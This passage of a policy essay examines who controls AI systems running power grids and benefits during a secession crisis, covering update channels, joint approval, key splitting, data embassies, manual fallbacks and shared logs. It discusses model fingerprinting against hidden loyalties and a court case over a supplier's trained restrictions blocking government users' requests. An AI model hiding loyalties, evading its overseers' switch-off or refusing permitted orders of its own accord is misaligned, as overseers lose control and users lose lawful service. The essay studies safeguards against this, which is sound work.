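Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This would help if, for example, different companies ran the benefits system and the power grid. It would help less within a single grid, where two controllers that obeyed different governments could work against each other, much as rival air traffic controllers gave pilots conflicting instructions over Somalia. Models from different companies may also reach the same answer because they learned from much the same text.

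The copies' agreement does less harm if they all refuse to transfer control. Neither government can then take over everything in a morning, and both still have to negotiate, as they would if their officials had split between them. But the copies can also all make the same mistake. A government would lose one office if a forged court order deceived a single clerk, but the same forgery could deceive every copy of the system at once.

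## What can be settled before a crisis?

An AI system can refuse to hand a region to either government only until someone replaces it, retrains it or switches it off, so any rule about whose orders it follows depends on who can do these things. In the electricity and benefits example, two governments and a company each hold part of the control over the system.

| Layer of control | What its holder can do | Holder in the example |
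|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Switch the machines off, disconnect them or copy the disks | Central state |
| Credentials | Give orders; add or remove other users | Both governments |
| Update channel | Install a new version or withhold security fixes | Foreign firm |
| Model | Shape, through training, what the system will do and refuse | Foreign firm |
| Contract | Set whose instructions the firm accepts; cancel the service | Regional government |

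The central state has custody of the machines, but if the disks are encrypted and it lacks the keys, it can only shut them down. Ukraine was in a similar position with the Soviet missiles on its territory in 1992. The region can cancel the contract, which would leave the central state with a system nobody maintains. The firm could decide the dispute with an update that accepts only one government's officials, and both governments can pressure the firm.

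### When is a supplier's influence a form of control?

In February 2026, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and in March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

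Two courts then examined how much control Anthropic had. In August, Judge Rita Lin found in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) that it was undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts either. To change the model, it has to train a complete replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it. The contract forbade the two uses, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce that limit. Lin ruled the designation unlawful.

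A month later, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges answered that the department could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. They accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that motive did not matter.

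Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with deceptive, subversive acts, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique of the ruling by the technology trade group CCIA. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree.

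Neither court found that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. But the appeals ruling is good evidence that a government may treat influence over the next version of a model as control, even if the supplier can't change the current one. In a secession crisis, each government could also suspect the firm of working for the other. On the majority's reading, a company that openly built the continuity rule into grid software might count as a security threat, because the software would refuse some government orders.

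One remedy is to require both governments to test and approve each new version of the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a fingerprint of a model right after training. A program turns the model's files into a short string of characters, and almost any change to the files produces a different string. If each government keeps a copy of the string, either can check that nobody has swapped the model. The fingerprint can't reveal a hidden loyalty that was there from the start. Joint approval would also delay urgent security fixes.

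### Two keys or three?

Joint approval is most useful for irreversible actions, such as deleting records, copying a voter roll or removing the other government's access. Designers can enforce it by splitting a credential, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each of three holders gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone doesn't help.

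The number of approvals affects how easily the system gets stuck. Suppose that each keyholder answers within an hour 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and approves any reasonable request:

| Approvals required | Chance of approval within an hour | Can one government block an order? |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 90.3% | Yes |
| Any two of three: both governments and an outsider | 99.3% | No, if the outsider approves |
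| All three | 85.7% | Yes |

The outside keyholder makes the system much more dependable, but also decides every dispute between the two governments. Irreversible actions could therefore reasonably require approval from both governments, and urgent, reversible ones approval from any two of the three keyholders.

An outside keyholder may also be unable to stay neutral. The Bank of England held about 31 tonnes of Venezuelan gold when two rival boards of Venezuela's central bank each claimed the right to instruct it. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British judges had to follow the UK government's decision on whom to recognise as Venezuela's president. A foreign company holding a region's credentials could face the same problem, so the agreement should specify what the company does when two people claim the same office. The safest instruction is probably to keep the credentials and approve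 nothing new.

Another approach is to divide command so that no single order reaches everything. For autonomous weapons, Davidson and colleagues propose either putting small groups of machines under different junior officers or requiring several people to approve orders to a large group, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person may command and using geofencing to confine each machine to a set area. On a power grid, engineers could each control their own district, so a minister who wanted a regional blackout would have to persuade many of them. This would slow the response to a real emergency and require keeping engineers whom the software was supposed to replace.

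Some of these safeguards need an agreed border. A geofence around Kurdistan would have been useless in Kirkuk, where the border itself was disputed. Davidson and colleagues also tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, but might be used against foreign invaders. Once a region declares independence, its government can call the central state's troops foreign invaders, while the central state still calls the region's people its citizens. The rule would then restrain only the central state, unless it fixed the borders as of a stated date.

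### One Guard, two commanders

In September 1957, a federal judge ordered Governor Orval Faubus to stop using the Arkansas National Guard against the nine Black students at Little Rock's Central High School. Faubus withdrew the Guard, and on 23 September a mob gathered at the school. The next day President Eisenhower took the Guard into federal service and sent about 1,000 army paratroopers. The Guard, which had turned the students away three weeks earlier, now had orders to protect them. It kept that duty after the paratroopers left in November, although some of the students later said that guardsmen ignored bullying.

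The Guard changed commanders without splitting because its members already knew the rule. They belong to both a state force and a federal one, and when the president lawfully calls them up, the governor's command over them ends. In 1990 the US Supreme Court compared this dual membership to owning several hats and wearing one at a time. A guardsman in Little Rock could therefore tell whose orders to follow without deciding whether Faubus or Eisenhower was right about segregation.

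Recent disputes concern when the president may take command of a state's National Guard. Donald Trump called up thousands of California guardsmen in June 2025 over the governor's objection, under a law that applies, among other cases, when the president cannot enforce federal law with "the regular forces". A federal judge ruled against him within a week, but an appeals court let him keep command while the case continued. In October, a judge blocked him from using Oregon's Guard in Portland. When the administration sent California guardsmen there instead, she blocked that too.

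That same month, an appeals court in the Illinois case let the guardsmen stay under federal command but barred the president from deploying them while the case continued. In December the Supreme Court voted six to three against letting the deployment go ahead. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the military, which makes the law much harder to use.

Designers of an AI system could copy the Guard's clear chain of command and the Illinois compromise. The system would recognise a new administrator as soon as a specified body certified the transfer, but she could not take irreversible actions until a court had ruled. The precedent has a serious limit because Faubus and the governors of 2025 accepted that federal courts had authority over them. When Lincoln used a similar power to call up state militias in April 1861, the governors of Virginia and at least five other slave states refused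 to send men.

### Records kept abroad

Estonia has prepared for the loss of its own territory by storing copies of essential databases, including its land, population and pension registers, in a Luxembourg data centre. Under a 2017 agreement between the two countries, the premises are protected like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. This "data embassy" would let the Estonian government prove who owned a house even if an invader had seized every server in Tallinn.

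Kosovo had no such copies. When Serbian forces withdrew in 1999, Serbian officials took many land and civil records with them. Serbia did not agree to provide copies until 2011, in talks run by the EU. Until then, Kosovo's courts had to decide property cases with incomplete evidence.

A region would find Estonia's arrangement hard to copy. Most regions can't sign such a treaty without the central state, and two governments might later claim the right to enter the same server room. A better version for a contested region would give both governments a permanent right to read the stored records but not to delete them. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since each extra copy of a population register is another that somebody can steal.

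### Running the region without the system

Besides copies of records, electricity companies need a way to restore power if they lose control of their systems. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the companies still employed people who knew how to use them.

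A region that wants the same protection must pay for crews and regular drills, even though the AI system makes both seem unnecessary. A complete separate grid costs far more. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania spent about €1.6 billion, mostly EU money, preparing to leave the Russian-controlled grid in February 2025. Under the bargaining model, a local fallback also strengthens the region's position in negotiations, so the central state may object to helping pay for it.

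Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. A similar switch for an AI that runs a power grid should hand control to local engineers. If it only shut the AI down, whoever held the switch could black out the region.

Buying AI from several suppliers may protect a region less than it seems. Davidson and colleagues warn that competing suppliers may all build on one developer's model, and would then share its faults and any hidden loyalties. Switching suppliers during a crisis is too slow to help. The Pentagon under Hegseth said it faced an urgent security risk, yet it allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude. Catalonia went from referendum to direct rule in less than four weeks in 2017.

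### Who settles a disagreement?

The agreement should name a court or arbitrator, but Cyprus shows the risk of relying on one too heavily. Its 1960 constitution created a constitutional court with one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president from abroad, the German lawyer Ernst Forsthoff. In April 1963 the court ruled against both communities in a dispute over separate town councils. The Greek Cypriot leadership would not accept the ruling, Forsthoff resigned in May, and fighting broke out in December. A neutral court can rule fairly, but it depends on others to carry out its rulings. An AI system designed to refuse any transfer the named court had not approved could help with enforcement.

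A fixed list of continuing services would leave the court with less to decide. The list should name each service, the people entitled to it and the account that funds it, and enough money should be set aside to cover the services for an agreed period. If a region's pensions cost €1 billion a month, a three-month reserve would hold €3 billion and, at 3 percent interest, cost about €90 million a year to maintain. The list would go out of date, so both governments would have to review it regularly while they were still on good terms.

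Shared logs are easier to set up. Forethought proposes that governments keep comprehensive records of how they use AI, that these have the legal status of official records, and that oversight bodies be alerted automatically when a system behaves suspiciously. OpenAI says in its principles for national security partnerships that it should not deploy powerful systems where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee their use". In a secession crisis, both governments would claim to be that actor, so each needs its own copy of a log that neither can alter. But the log could help the winner punish clerks who followed the loser's orders, so it should record which office gave an order and seal the names of junior staff until a court asks for them.

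### Would any central state agree?

A central state has good reasons to refuse. These terms would take away its ability to shut off the region's grid, which was worth 12.5 to it in the bargaining example. Ministers may also see any outside approval as a surrender of sovereignty. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument about Anthropic in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing that a supplier can't expect to join military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

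That objection is strong for armies but much weaker for pensions or land records. Joint approval also protects the central state, since a regional minister could not lock central officials out either. Many of the same measures also help against hackers. If deleting the benefit rolls requires approval from two separate offices, a criminal who steals one password can't delete them. A government could therefore adopt such measures as ordinary security, without mentioning secession.

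Central governments have accepted limits on their own powers before, as Spain did in 2022 when it made emergency takeovers of networks subject to court review. The central and regional governments can reach agreement most easily when no referendum is expected and neither knows which of them the terms will restrain. Once a regional parliament has set a date for a vote, the central government will probably agree to little more than shared logs and copies of records.

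### What if both governments have to approve in an emergency?

Cyprus also shows how a veto meant to protect one group can become a bargaining tool. Its constitution required tax laws to win separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members of parliament. In 1961 the Turkish Cypriot members refused to renew the existing tax laws, largely because of disputes over other parts of the constitution, which left the republic without a valid income tax law.

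The same worry arose in the Anthropic dispute. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. The Northern District of California found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Still, a commander who had to phone a company for permission during an attack could fairly complain.

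Urgent decisions should not require joint approval. Engineers should be able to cut power under the agreed emergency schedule without asking either government, and either government alone should be able to order a service restored once the engineers confirm that it is safe. Other emergency orders could take effect at once but lapse after perhaps 48 hours unless both governments or the named court renewed them. A government could abuse this by declaring one emergency after another, so the agreement should bar it from repeating an order that has lapsed.

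These rules will not cover every emergency. If a dam is about to fail and the only way to save a town is to flood farmland across the disputed border, the action is both urgent and irreversible. The engineer on duty should decide, with the AI system's advice, and the agreement should protect her from punishment by either government if she acted in good faith.
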